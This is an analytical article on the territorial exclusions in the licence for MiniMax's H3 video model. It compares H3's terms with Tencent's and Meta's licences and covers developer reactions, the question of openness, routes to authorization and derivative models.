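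It seems more likely that MiniMax's lawyers started with Tencent's list and saw no reason to shorten it than that they studied all three places and reached the same conclusion on their own. MiniMax added only the US, which is also the only one of the four places for which it cites a specific dispute. Tencent is not a defendant in that case, and its license doesn't exclude the US.

### Meta excluded companies instead of places

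Meta had excluded the EU from some of its models even earlier. In September 2024 it released Llama 3.2, a family of open-weights models that included multimodal versions, which can process images as well as text. Under its Use Policy, Meta does not license the multimodal versions to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there, though they can still get the text-only versions.

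The restriction is in the use policy, which Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires users to follow. Meta repeated the clause for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. All three versions exempt end users of a product that contains the model, as in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025).

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives several examples. A company based outside the EU may sell a product built on the multimodal models to European customers, and developers in its EU office may work on that product. Someone who lives in the EU and works directly for a non-EU company may use the models for the job, but not for a personal project at home. An EU-based affiliate of a non-EU company may not take part in the development.

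H3's clause produces nearly the opposite results, if the ban depends on where someone uses the model:

| Situation | Meta's clause | H3's standard license |
|---|---|---|
| A Tokyo company sells an app containing the model in Germany | Permitted | Not permitted |
| An engineer in the Tokyo company's Berlin office runs the model for work | Permitted | Not permitted |
| A customer in Berlin uses the finished app | Permitted | Not permitted |
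| A Berlin company runs the model on a server in Tokyo | Not permitted | Unclear |

Under Meta's rule, a Tokyo startup can sell a Llama app in Germany, but a German startup may not build the same app for its own market. The rule is hard on European developers but affects European consumers little. H3's standard license bars both startups from selling an H3 app in Germany, wherever they develop it.

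MiniMax's description of its exclusion sounds more like Meta's rule than the Community License's, because it invites "US-based persons" to apply for a license. If MiniMax had used Meta's wording, the Singapore studio could show its advertisement in Berlin, and someone in Chicago could use a Japanese video app that runs on H3. But Meta's wording would be less useful to a developer that wants to shift its EU duties onto a foreign app maker. Shifting those duties requires a clear exclusion of both distribution and use in the EU, and Meta expressly allows products containing its models to be sold there.

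Meta's clause also does not restrict Outputs. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has let people use Llama's Outputs to train other AI models, with attribution. H3's license prohibits training other AI models on H3's Outputs anywhere in the world.

Meta backed its restriction with a technical barrier. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes a notice on the multimodal models' Hugging Face pages saying that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU". MiniMax put H3 on Hugging Face without such a barrier.

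The policy gives no reason for the exclusion. Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch* attributes it to Meta's disputes with European data-protection authorities, which began after Meta announced plans to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, photos and videos. If that is right, Meta, like MiniMax, withheld a model from a place where it was already in a dispute over training data. Neither company withdrew all its AI products from the place where it was in a dispute.

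### Did anyone exclude the United States before MiniMax?

The license for Huawei's language model also banned its use and installation in the EU, as a commenter pointed out in a July 2025 discussion, *Huawei releases an open weight model trained on Huawei Ascend GPUs*. The commenter asked whether a license could state that such a ban exists only to protect the developer and will not be enforced.

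The best-known exclusions compare as follows:

| Model | Date | Who or what is excluded | Are Outputs covered? | Size limit | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama 3.2, multimodal versions | September 2024 | People and companies based in the EU | No | 700 million monthly users | None in the policy; Slator cites data protection |
| Tencent HunyuanVideo | December 2024 | EU, UK, South Korea | Probably, as in Image 3.0 | 100 million monthly users | None known |
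| Meta Llama 4, multimodal versions | April 2025 | People and companies based in the EU | No | 700 million monthly users | None in the policy |
| Tencent Hunyuan Image 3.0 | September 2025 | EU, UK, South Korea | Yes | 100 million monthly users | None in the license |
| MiniMax H3 | August 2026 | EU, UK, South Korea, US | Yes | $20 million in yearly revenue | Lawsuit for the US, regulation for the others |
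| MiniMax H3-Image | November 2026 | EU, UK, South Korea, US | Unclear | Unclear | None known |

*Open Video Gen Closes the Gap*, an article on HunyuanVideo's release, is the source for that model's user limit.

Of these licenses, only MiniMax's exclude the US. On the H3 download page, Shinku guessed that H3 was "probably the first model prohibited in USA". That is plausible for a widely used model, but an obscure one could easily have excluded the US earlier, because developers have published very many models under their own terms and nobody keeps a complete register of licenses. The only later model in the table that excludes the US is MiniMax's own H3-Image.

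### MiniMax's licenses before H3

MiniMax had not limited its open models by country before H3, though it had often changed its other license terms.

| Model | Date | What it generates | Territorial limit | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-01 and VL-01 | January 2025 | Text | None | Free, except for companies with over 100 million monthly users |
| M2 | October 2025 | Text | None under its original MIT license | Free under its original MIT license |
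| M2.5 | February 2026 | Text | None | Free |
| M2.7 | Spring 2026 | Text | None | Only with written authorization |
| M3 | June 2026 | Text | None | Free up to $20 million in revenue, after notifying MiniMax |
| H3 | August 2026 | Video with sound | Four territories excluded | Free up to $20 million in revenue, in the August 5 version |
| Music 3 | August 2026 | Music | None reported | Free below $20 million in revenue |
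| H3-Image | November 2026 | Images | Four territories excluded | Unclear |

The license for Text-01 and its companion VL-01, which also processes images, closely resembles Meta's. MiniMax required products to display "Built with MiniMax AI", where Meta requires "Built with Llama". Anyone who used the models to train another AI model had to start its name with "MiniMax", as Meta requires with "Llama". MiniMax had therefore borrowed license terms before it used Tencent's for H3, which is common because companies rarely write software licenses from scratch.

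MiniMax first labeled M2 with the MIT license, a short and very permissive standard text. It later changed the label to "modified-mit" (rogeryoungh, *Update LICENSE*). For M2.5, MiniMax (2026) wrote a longer license that granted worldwide rights. It dropped the Text-01 license's limit on large companies, its requirement to display MiniMax's name and its ban on improving other language models.

### The dispute over M2.7

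MiniMax reversed course with M2.7, whose license allowed non-commercial use but required prior written authorization for anything "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation" (MiniMax, 2026). Developers complained in MiniMax's Hugging Face thread that a more permissive draft had been online six hours before the release. MiniMax had also attached an MIT license to M2.7's code in an earlier version of the files.

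The new definition caused an immediate problem for programmers, who are the main users of the M-series. Read literally, it seemed to stop them from using M2.7 to write code for a commercial application. One developer gave the example of a hobbyist who uses the model over a weekend to fix a bug in a Linux graphics driver. Companies around the world run Linux commercially, so the patch could end up in their products.

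Ryan Lee, the head of developer relations who later explained H3's exclusions, answered the critics in the thread. He agreed that MiniMax should not have called the license "modified MIT". He said there had been "real internal disagreement" over whether to release M2.7 openly at all, and called the license the best outcome he could get. He warned that a mass backlash against an imperfect release would make it harder for him to argue for the next one.

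Lee said MiniMax restricted commercial use because other companies were hosting its models badly. He said some compressed the models too heavily or set them up incorrectly, some substituted a different model, and customers blamed MiniMax for the poor results. Several developers replied that this was a trademark problem, and that MiniMax could let everyone run the model while controlling who used its name.

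BestHub reports that MiniMax then added a clause expressly allowing people to run M2.7 themselves for coding and other personal purposes, after Lee had said such use was "absolutely allowed and free". A few months later, MiniMax released M3 on much easier terms. A company with less than $20 million in revenue only had to display "Built with MiniMax M3" and send MiniMax one email. Developers thanked MiniMax for listening, though one complained that the definition of commercial use was still ambiguous.

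H3's license appears to combine MiniMax's M3 license with Tencent's Hunyuan license. Its revenue limit and the phrase "separate, prior written authorization from MiniMax" come from the M3 license, and most of the rest follows the Hunyuan text. The M3 license had no territorial clause, so MiniMax must have decided to add one for H3.

MiniMax released M3 in June, shortly after the judge refused to dismiss the studios' case, and M3's license covers the US, so the lawsuit alone didn't make MiniMax avoid American users. MiniMax had also appointed an EU representative for M3, so it wasn't avoiding European regulation altogether. M3's training data included video, but MiniMax's training summary describes it as a "text-output model". M3 can describe a scene from *Star Wars* but can't produce a picture of it, so the studios would have much more trouble proving that it copied their films.

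### Music 3 and H3-Image

MiniMax released two more open-weights generators after H3, and they provide a rough test of its reasons.

Music 3 came out in August, the same month as H3's weights. FenomAI's *MiniMax Music3*, a page for a converted copy of the model, lists the license's notable terms: naming the model in commercial products, getting authorization above $20 million in revenue, keeping to a list of acceptable uses, and disclosing when published music is AI-generated. It doesn't mention a territorial limit, which such a list would probably include. AEmotionStudio's *MiniMax Music 3* redistributes the weights, with the license attached, for use in an offline music program.

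H3-Image, which generates and edits pictures, followed on November 10. EconoTimes' *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026) reports that its license excludes the same four territories as H3's. The article doesn't mention whether the exclusion extends to pictures made with the model. As with H3, MiniMax put the weights on Hugging Face and sells access through an API. The list price is about 2 cents for a small picture and 7 cents for a 4K one.

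The two visual models have the exclusion, and the music model apparently doesn't. This is hard to reconcile with a general policy of keeping MiniMax's technology away from Western countries. Such a policy should have covered Music 3 and also M3, which is useful to far more businesses than a video generator.

The pattern fits the Hollywood lawsuit much better. A still picture of Spider-Man can infringe copyright just as a video can, and the studios have also sued the image generator Midjourney. A song generator could imitate a film's soundtrack, but the studios' complaint against MiniMax is about characters on screen, which a song generator can't produce.

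But music models carry copyright risks too. American record labels sued the AI music services Suno and Udio in 2024, and the Munich ruling against OpenAI concerned song lyrics, which makes it more relevant to Music 3 than to H3. If MiniMax excluded places wherever its models carried a serious copyright risk, the Music 3 license should exclude at least the US and the EU. The H3 exclusions look more like a response to the lawsuit MiniMax already faces than a general policy on copyright.

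The pattern suggests that MiniMax excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea because of their rules about images of people. The EU's nudification ban and the British and Korean laws on sexual deepfakes apply to H3 and H3-Image but hardly affect a music generator. Music 3 could still raise likeness problems by imitating a real person's voice, but the harshest penalties are for sexual images. The AI Act's paperwork for developers doesn't explain the EU's exclusion well, because MiniMax accepted those duties for M3 without excluding Europe.

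### What else could explain the difference

If MiniMax restricted H3 to protect its API sales, it should have restricted M3 too, because language models account for much of the demand on its Open Platform. The same motive could explain why it treated Music 3 differently, since Music 3 may have fewer paying customers than H3.

MiniMax may also want control over who hosts H3, given Lee's complaints about M2.7. American and European cloud companies need MiniMax's permission to offer H3 from their own servers, so MiniMax can choose partners that run it properly. But a rule about hosting would do this more directly, and would also apply to a careless host in Singapore. MiniMax had also relaxed the commercial terms for M3, even though its language models were the ones other companies had hosted badly.

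The internal disagreement Lee described may have continued. People at MiniMax who opposed open releases might have accepted H3 only with the largest legal risks removed, and cared less about a music model. This explanation is compatible with the lawsuit and the rules on likeness, since opponents of a release would cite both.

MiniMax may also have reused H3's license for H3-Image in November without making a new decision. The two share a name, and Tencent used one license for video, pictures and 3D objects. If MiniMax did the same, H3-Image adds little evidence about its reasons, and Music 3 is the only later release that really tests them.

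## How developers, the press and analysts reacted

MiniMax called H3 "An Open Model" in the title of its July 31 launch post but didn't publish the license until three days later, so reporters at first had only the company's description. Baptista wrote for Reuters that users would be able to download and customize H3, and that the release would extend Chinese developers' open-weights approach to video, where many prominent models remain proprietary. Open Source For You expected businesses to run H3 privately and keep sensitive data under their own control. A company in Frankfurt that needed to do this then found that the standard license didn't cover it.

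### Complaints about the launch

The most detailed criticism came from a developer, whom Ryan Lee of MiniMax addressed as Slyrox, in the license thread that MiniMax opened on Hugging Face. Slyrox thanked MiniMax for its transparency but found the launch strategy hard to understand, because the company had courted the open-model community and then released a license that shut out "a substantial part of that very community". Slyrox asked why MiniMax had built so much hype without "clearly communicating these restrictions before release", whether it had a realistic timeline for lifting them, and what a hobbyist would have to demonstrate to get a license.

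Lee replied that applicants would get access automatically and linked to the form, which largely answered the question about hobbyists. He didn't give a timeline or explain why MiniMax had kept quiet about the exclusions until August 3. Another commenter asked how MiniMax could verify that an applicant wouldn't misuse the model, and Lee didn't address that in the thread either. Someone else wrote only "Too bad I can't read", apparently a joke about ignoring the license.

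The complaint about timing is hard to rebut, whether or not the lawsuit justified excluding Americans. The studios had sued ten months before the launch, and the judge had refused in May to dismiss the case, so MiniMax knew its main reason for the US exclusion well before July 31. Its lawyers may still have been working on the wording, but MiniMax could have warned people with one sentence saying that the license would not cover every country.

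Some developers were satisfied with the explanation. Shinku had asked how a company could ban Americans from a model hosted in the US. After getting a link to the Q&A, Shinku replied that it explained everything and closed the discussion. In the license thread, one developer offered to help Lee with H3's software, data collection and training.

### Building on the weights anyway

Many developers started using the model. By August 4, a group called PipeNetwork had converted H3 to MLX, Apple's software for running AI models on its own chips. Willison used this version for his skunk video. His post covers the download, the running time and the bad sound, but doesn't mention the license.

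Outside developers had made about 300 new models from H3 within two weeks of its release, according to 钛媒体's November article *下跌周期中的MinMax*. One of them, H3 Max from the American company fal, could generate a five-second clip in three seconds. Someone used it to run a 24-hour AI livestream, which is practical only if the model makes video faster than viewers watch it.

H3's license still lets developers outside the four Excluded Territories do this kind of work, which outsiders can't do with Seedance because ByteDance keeps the weights private.

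How much the exclusion matters depends on the user. Atlas Cloud recommends its hosted API for customers who make fewer than about 100 clips a month, which would cost about $70 at its price of $0.70 for five seconds. It recommends the download for people who make more clips, want to train H3 further, or have material that must stay on site. It says anyone in an Excluded Territory should use the API. Atlas Cloud has an interest in that advice, but it is reasonable to distinguish between occasional users and those with greater needs. Losing access to the weights has little practical effect on an occasional user, but a studio that wants to train H3 on its own characters can't do that through Atlas Cloud's API.

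The 300 models show that developers wanted the weights, but they don't resolve Slyrox's complaint. The count doesn't distinguish models made under the standard license from those made with separate authorization or without permission. It also omits work that cautious companies in the Excluded Territories decided not to start.

### Who got the blame

The first Chinese reports barely mentioned the exclusion. At lunchtime on August 3, Caijing announced that MiniMax had "officially open-sourced" H3 and listed the chipmakers and platforms that supported it, but didn't mention that the license left out four territories. That morning, 钛媒体 had published a commentary titled *天下苦闭源模型久矣，MiniMax要做多模态领域的Deepseek* (roughly, "The world has suffered under closed models for too long; MiniMax wants to be the DeepSeek of multimodal AI"). The article notes that MiniMax's shares had risen more than 10% that day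 and treats the rise as the market's judgment of H3. The comparison with DeepSeek makes H3's license sound less restrictive than it is, because DeepSeek released R1, the language model that made it famous, under the MIT license, which excludes no country.

By nine that evening, Chinese media were covering the exclusion too. A headline in Kuai Keji (快科技), a technology outlet, said that MiniMax had no choice and that the ban was the Americans' own fault. The outlet argued that the reason was less conspiratorial than many people thought. American companies had sued MiniMax, and American users lost out because it wanted to avoid further legal trouble. Kuai Keji added that those users could still apply if they accepted responsibility for how they used the model. CBINews, a trade publication, made nearly the same argument the next morning. It expressly rejected a geopolitical motive and called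 the restriction a defensive measure to avoid weakening MiniMax's position in the American court.

This matches what Lee said about the US. Both outlets list all four Excluded Territories but give a reason for only one of them. The CBINews headline attributes the exclusion of "Europe and America" to copyright, although MiniMax cites regulation for Europe. CBINews also reports that some users could no longer download H3 normally, but the files were open to anyone on Hugging Face.

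Blaming "the Americans" also treats two groups with different interests as one. Three film companies sued MiniMax over its hosted video service. The hobbyists and startups that lost permission to use H3 had nothing to do with the case, and MiniMax chose to respond to it by excluding them.

In South Korea, 박 reported the story for iNews24 on August 5 without blaming anyone. The headline lists South Korea first among the restricted markets, ahead of the US and the EU. The article attributes the restriction to regulation and copyright, says Koreans can apply for authorization or pay for the API, and ends with H3's high rankings. It suggests that South Korea's own rules might be part of the reason, which the two Chinese articles leave out.

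박's report relays an article published the same day by the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. The *Post* saw the exclusion as part of a trend among Chinese AI companies, which were tightening their licensing and compliance in major markets, whatever their general policy on open releases. It linked the trend to the spread of copyright lawsuits over training data and AI-generated material. Tencent's Hunyuan licenses are evidence of this trend in the EU, the UK and South Korea. But MiniMax had released M3 without any territorial limit two months earlier, so the trend didn't extend to all its models.

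Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, chose a more confrontational headline for his newsletter on Chinese AI. Reletter's directory page for the newsletter, *AI Under Heaven*, lists the August issue as "MiniMax Just Locked Out the West". In the teaser, MiniMax tells the West, "no open-weights for you."

The excluded territories only partly match what people usually call the West. The license allows use in Canada, Norway, Switzerland and Australia, so Colville's own institute can use H3 under the standard terms. It excludes South Korea but not Japan, although both are American allies in Asia. MiniMax also kept selling H3 through its API in every country Colville could have meant. Still, the US and the EU make up most of the West, so the headline was roughly right for developers there.

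### A retreat from open releases?

Analysts had been asking since the spring whether Chinese companies would stop giving their best models away. CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* took M2.7 as a sign that they would, because MiniMax at first offered that language model only through APIs. MiniMax later released M2.7's weights under a license that restricted commercial use, so CIW was wrong about the weights but right that MiniMax was becoming less generous.

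Money is the most common explanation. An April column in the Taipei Times (2026) argued that fierce competition at home was forcing Chinese AI companies to find ways to earn money, and that MiniMax and its rival Zhipu had faced more pressure from shareholders since going public. In September, AGI-Signal, writing for 钛媒体, argued that Chinese companies were turning open-source licenses into a way to charge customers abroad. The $20 million revenue limit in H3's license fits that argument well, but the territorial ban fits it only indirectly, by leaving the API as the easiest legal option in four rich markets.

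In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2026) compares China's free models with Huawei's approach to telecoms. In Sharma's account, Chinese companies give away the weights, sell the products and services around them, and profit from customers' dependence. Sharma wasn't writing about H3, but MiniMax similarly gives away H3-Base and charges for the modules that prepare the prompt and produce 2K video. However, the license's exclusion works against this strategy because it discourages American and European businesses from building on the weights and becoming dependent on them.

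In July, before H3 came out, Colville had considered whether the Chinese government would keep allowing open releases. Some people expected it to end them once a Chinese company came close to matching Mythos, an Anthropic model considered too powerful for general release. Then Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and newspapers took this as support for open models. In ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, Colville points out that the phrase is an official slogan from 2017 and covers the sharing of almost any AI research or technology. He thinks it is vague enough to let the government withhold the most advanced models, and he expects open and closed models to coexist.

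H3's license is weak evidence of government restrictions. If Beijing had wanted to keep H3 from Americans, it probably would not have let MiniMax sell them API access or post the weights on an American website. Some companies outside China have also become less open. The Batch (2026), a newsletter from the American education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Germany's Black Forest Labs had usually released weights for some of its FLUX models but offered FLUX 3 only through an API.

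In July, MiniMax was building a model with 2.7 trillion parameters and planned to release it openly as early as the third quarter, according to a report in The Information cited by Constantin (2026) in *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it*. It has since released the weights of Music 3 and H3-Image, and TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026) reports the release of another language model on October 23. M3.1 Flash has about a sixth as many parameters as the model planned in July.

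The clearest step back came on December 7. AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that MiniMax was delaying the release of its M4 model's weights. The company's head of AI safety said that an M4 model had broken several encryption algorithms submitted to NIST, the American standards agency. The delay goes further than H3's license because nobody in any country can download M4 for now. It is also much closer to what Colville had described, because MiniMax is holding the weights back over concern that the model may be dangerous. A video generator doesn't raise that concern, so H3's exclusions were a poor guide to what MiniMax would do with M4.

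### Is H3 open?

The Batch titled its August article on H3 "MiniMax's State-of-the-Art Video Model Is Only Minimally Open". It praised the model and welcomed the chance to see how a leading video generator works, but objected to the missing modules and above all to the territorial ban. It argued that the only country-specific limits in a license for weights should be on uses that would break that country's laws. It considers a model open only if everyone is free to obtain, study and use it.

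H3's license already forbids unlawful uses, so on this view the territorial ban only blocks lawful ones. An advertising agency in Chicago that makes clips of its own products harms no one but needs MiniMax's permission. MiniMax could reply that The Batch considers only what users do, while the company must also consider its own liability for releasing the weights, which would remain even if users behaved better.

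H3 is not open *source* under the most widely used definition of the term, which the nonprofit Open Source Initiative maintains. Its fifth criterion says that a license must not discriminate against any person or group. The Initiative explains that a license may remind users to obey export laws but may not write such restrictions into its own terms. H3's license therefore fails this criterion even if all of MiniMax's legal worries are justified.

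Arguing that the license discriminates between places rather than people would be a weak defense. An American can use H3 in Tokyo, but few people can move abroad to run a video model. Even without the territorial ban, H3 would not be open source. The definition requires that people be free to use the software for any purpose, including commercial ones, so the revenue limit and the ban on using H3 to improve other AI models would each disqualify it. The Initiative's separate definition for AI, from 2024, also requires the training code and detailed information about the training data, and MiniMax has published neither.

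Some of the confusion comes from translation. Chinese outlets routinely use 开源, literally "open source", for any release of weights, which may be why MiniMax announced in English that H3 was "now open source". Scientific American says Xi's speech in Shanghai also blurred the distinction between open weights and open source.

The case for calling H3 "open weights" is that the term describes whether people can get the model, whatever the license lets them do with it. MiniMax published H3's main network in full, so anyone can inspect it, which is not true of Seedance or Veo. A separate term for this is useful because researchers and programmers care whether the files are public even when they dislike the license.

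Slyrox rejected this reasoning and argued that weights are "not meaningfully open" if many of the people they were advertised to can't legally use them. The objection has some force, because by the access test alone, a model would count as open weights even if its license permitted nothing. Programmers have long used the term "source-available" for software whose code people can read but may not use freely. No equally common term exists for weights, so "open weights" covers everything from models under the MIT license to H3. The label is accurate for H3, but developers in the Excluded Territories couldn't tell from it that the license excluded them.

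## How H3 is used in the excluded territories

People in the US, the EU, the UK and South Korea can use H3 lawfully through a hosted service, with authorization from MiniMax, or under a commercial license from Comfy, the company behind ComfyUI. The weights are public, so people there can also download them without going through any of these routes. In October, a team at Nvidia and the American video company Pika published tools built on H3, at least one of them reportedly with MiniMax's authorization.

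### Paying for a hosted service

A customer in Chicago opens an account with MiniMax or a reseller and pays for each second of video. Atlas Cloud documented one such job from start to finish, a five-second advertisement for an invented brand of cold-brew coffee:

1. It generated a picture of the can with OpenAI's GPT Image 2, for about 17 cents.
2. It uploaded the picture to H3, which gives the clip the same proportions as the picture.
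3. It chose 2K resolution and a length of five seconds. Software that calls the API has to specify both.
4. It wrote a prompt describing the camera movement, the words on screen and the voiceover.
5. It downloaded the clip, which cost 70 cents, and logged the time, the model, the price and the terms of service that applied.

A version with a Spanish or Japanese voiceover would cost another 70 cents, and the agency could show all the versions in the US and Europe.

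Comfy Cloud, which runs ComfyUI workflows on rented servers, is another option. Comfy says a subscription includes commercial rights to what customers generate, so they need no separate license. Comfy doesn't mention the Excluded Territories in that statement, so a business in one of them should get written confirmation that its subscription covers its country.

A studio that has to keep its files on its own machines can't use a hosted service, so it needs permission to run the weights.

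### Applying to MiniMax

MiniMax linked to its application form in the license Q&A. At launch, the form was on Feishu, an office platform owned by ByteDance, whose Seedance models compete with H3.

In the Q&A, MiniMax says it reviews each applicant's plans and safeguards, but Ryan Lee's remark that applicants "will auto get access" suggests that approval may be a formality. MiniMax mentions no fee in the Q&A and doesn't describe what an authorization contains.

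MiniMax asks applicants to meet the rules of their own region, so an authorization may cover only that region. An authorization for the US might let a Chicago studio run H3 there but not show the clips in Germany. A studio with international clients should ask MiniMax to list the countries where the studio may use both the model and its Outputs.

The form is harder for individuals to complete because it requires a company's full legal name. After Lee posted the link, one commenter asked what a hobbyist without a company should enter to have the authorization issued to them. Lee had not replied by August 4. A hobbyist who entered their own name might well be approved, especially if approval is automatic. But an authorization issued to a company that doesn't exist would be poor protection, so it would be safer to ask MiniMax for one that names the person.

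### Buying a license from Comfy

Comfy has sold commercial licenses for MiniMax's models since late August and is the only official reseller. One agreement covers H3 and the audio and music models, for customers who run them on their own hardware. The buyer requests a license through a contact form and receives a quote, as Comfy doesn't publish prices. It offers two tiers:

| | Professional | Enterprise |
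|---|---|---|
| Intended customer | Studios and teams that make work for clients | Companies that build MiniMax's models into a product |
| Payment | Fixed monthly price | Yearly agreement, priced by volume |
| Users | Up to 10 | No limit |
| Model versions | Distilled open-weight versions | All versions, including undistilled weights |

Customers may sell what they generate, use H3 for client work, and train it on their own characters, style or products. They may not resell or sublicense the model, run a model marketplace, or offer H3 to others as a hosted service. A startup in London could use H3 to make property videos for estate agents, but it would have to negotiate with MiniMax before selling general access to H3 through its own API.

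The meaning of "distilled" in the Professional tier is unclear. It could refer to fast versions such as FastH3, which need only a few passes. In that case, a Professional customer would have no right to run the ordinary H3-Base. But the weights MiniMax published in August are also distilled in one respect, since MiniMax trained them to produce in a single pass what normally takes two. "Undistilled weights" could then mean an earlier version that MiniMax never released. The difference affects quality and price, so a buyer should ask which files the license covers.

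Comfy says the license is available globally, which suggests that it lifts the ban for customers in the four territories. But Comfy's help page doesn't mention the Excluded Territories, so a buyer in one of them would want to check that the contract does.

The page also doesn't list any required safeguards, although MiniMax asks all direct applicants for them. Comfy may put them in the contract. If it doesn't, a company can pay to use H3 without addressing MiniMax's stated reason for the exclusion.

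### Who actually needs Comfy's license?

Comfy's rule that all local commercial work needs a license conflicts with the August 5 Community License, which allows free commercial use to those who qualify. MiniMax does not appear to have withdrawn that permission. In November, more than two months after Comfy became the reseller, 江 wrote that the current public license still allowed free commercial use to those who qualify, with the same $20 million limit and the same four Excluded Territories. Comfy's rule would make sense for customers in the US, where the free permission doesn't apply, but Comfy states it for everyone.

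Put together, the two licenses work roughly like this for people who run H3 on their own machines:

| User | Is the Community License enough? | Would Comfy's license help? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore studio with $3 million in revenue, showing its clips in Asia | Yes, for free | Not needed |
| The same studio, showing a clip in Berlin | No | Probably, if the contract covers Germany |
| Japanese company with $25 million in revenue from products that use H3 | No | Yes |
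| Chicago studio of any size | No | Yes, if the contract covers the US |
| Texas hobbyist who earns nothing from H3 | No | Poor fit, since Comfy sells it for commercial work |

Hobbyists are the worst served because Comfy has no license designed for them, MiniMax asks for a company on its form, and the hosted API doesn't let them train the model or experiment with its code.

### Does anything stop a download?

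Hugging Face lets model owners require visitors to log in and request access. MiniMax didn't use this feature for H3, and the sample code on its download page fetches the model without a login.

This partly answers Shinku's question about how an American website could host a model that Americans have no license to use. MiniMax uploaded the files itself, and uploaders normally give Hugging Face permission to host their models under the site's own terms, so Hugging Face doesn't need the Community License to do so. That doesn't give a visitor in Texas permission to use the model, though they can still download it.

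Closing the original page would achieve little by now, because developers have put converted and modified copies in many other repositories. Some of them pass the restriction on. On *hyperflow*, the page for an eight-step version of H3, videorebirth tells visitors that by downloading the files they accept the Community License, and that the license doesn't cover the EU, the UK, South Korea or the US without MiniMax's authorization. However, nobody checks where visitors live.

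Public accounts of H3 up to early December mention no lawsuit, takedown request or warning letter from MiniMax over the territorial clause. There may still have been some, since a company that received a private warning would have little reason to publicize it. Hobbyists are unlikely targets because they are hard to find and suing one would cost far more than it could recover.

Companies have more to lose. A Los Angeles studio that sells an advertisement may have to tell its client which model it used and under what license, and an investor may ask a startup for the same information. The clause can therefore constrain businesses even if MiniMax never sues anyone.

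### What the download figures measure

江 reports 24 million downloads and 300 derivatives as of late August. MiniMax gave much higher figures at a partner event on December 6. 鞭牛士Bianews' *MiniMax闫俊杰：H3累计下载量破2亿次，近30天约26次/秒* (2026) reports 205 million downloads, 1,893 derivative repositories, and more than 100 universities and laboratories worldwide using H3. Downloads averaged about 26 a second over the previous 30 days.

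That rate works out to

26 × 86,400 × 30 ≈ 67 million downloads in 30 days,

or about a third of the total since August. The early figure of 24 million implies about 12 a second, so the pace had roughly doubled.

These downloads can't all come from people saving a copy of H3. Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Open Source Weights* puts the smallest useful set of files at 42.5 GB. At 26 complete copies a second, Hugging Face and any other hosts would have to send more than a terabyte every second for this model alone.

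Hugging Face's download counter generally registers requests for particular files in a repository, often a small configuration file, rather than complete copies. A company that runs H3 on rented servers can add thousands of downloads if each server requests that file whenever it starts. Automated tests inflate the count in the same way. But someone who downloads H3 once and copies it to ten machines adds only one download.

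The download counter on a model's Hugging Face page also covers only the past month, and it omits some models. Hugging Face shows no number for TenStrip's *Krea2 H3 Style Lora*, an H3 adapter, because it doesn't track that repository. MiniMax must therefore have taken its total from another source or added several figures together, possibly including downloads of derivatives or downloads from other sites.

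The 205 million figure is good evidence that a lot of software is loading H3 and that its use grew during the autumn. We can infer very little from it about how many people use the model, and we can't tell how many of them are in the Excluded Territories because MiniMax hasn't broken the figure down by country.

The derivative count is easier to interpret, since each repository contains something somebody made. But a compressed copy, a small style adapter and a major retraining project all count the same. 江 cautions that the large number of derivatives doesn't prove H3 has become an industry standard.

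### Nvidia's route to 2K and 4K

On October 28, researchers from Nvidia and MIT published Open-H3-Regenerate-2K, a downloadable substitute for MiniMax's hosted 2K module. *一周两项开源成果，英伟达、Pika接连“深挖”MiniMaxH3*, a column on the Chinese investor site 东方财富网, describes how it works.

The team left H3's main network and video autoencoder unchanged and trained only a LoRA. The software first enlarges the latent of a low-resolution draft. H3 then makes three passes at the higher resolution, using the LoRA and adapters from other developers. Three passes can be enough because the draft sets the scene, layout and movement, so H3 only has to redo the detail. The output can be 2560×1440 or 3840×2160 (4K), and 4K is a higher resolution than MiniMax's own module produces.

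The team also made the process faster. On one Nvidia B200 processor, enlarging, refining and decoding a clip of about five seconds at 2K took 87.26 seconds before the optimizations and 22.45 seconds after, not counting the time to make the draft. About 13 of the 65 seconds saved came from a faster decoder that the team had released earlier.

Open-H3-Regenerate-2K may not match MiniMax's module on every job. MiniMax's module uses all the original references, while the Nvidia team's software uses an adapter made for FL2VA, the checkpoint that takes text and first or last frames. If the label on a bottle is sharp in the first frame, that frame could be enough to reproduce it. But if the only sharp picture of the label was a separate reference, the software probably has to work from the prompt and the blurred letters in the draft.

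### Pika H3 Flex

Pika retrained H3 itself. It released H3 Flex on October 29, which was already October 30 in China, so accounts of the release give both dates. 东方财富网 describes three stages:

1. Pika trained H3 further on its own collection of video with sound.
2. It distilled the result from 50 steps to six. The technique, projected distribution matching distillation, belongs to the same family as the one behind FastH3.
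3. It trained adapters to improve the look and sharpness of the clips and how closely they follow instructions. This stage used scores for finished clips and comparisons in which one clip was better than another.

H3 Flex consists of two adapters for H3's original weights. One handles text and first or last frames, and the other handles mixed references. H3 Flex makes clips of about 5 to 15 seconds with stereo sound. In Pika's own tests, it scored highest of the models compared on five measures of picture and sound quality. It ranked eighth on the text-to-video leaderboard of Arena, a site where people vote on AI models, and first among the open models there.

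Pika divided its product much as MiniMax had. According to gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026), the downloadable version generates video at 480p or 768p, and Pika's paid API offers higher resolutions. The API can also split the soundtrack into dialogue, music, effects, foley (everyday sounds such as footsteps) and background noise, so that an editor can adjust each separately.

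The release also got attention inside the Excluded Territories. Spider's Web told Polish readers in the headline of *Wygenerujesz film szybciej, niż go obejrzysz. Pika H3 Flex bije rekordy* (2026) that they could generate a film faster than they could watch it. To do this at home, they would need H3's weights as well as Pika's adapters, and the Community License doesn't permit running those weights in Poland because it is in the EU.

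### Which projects have authorization

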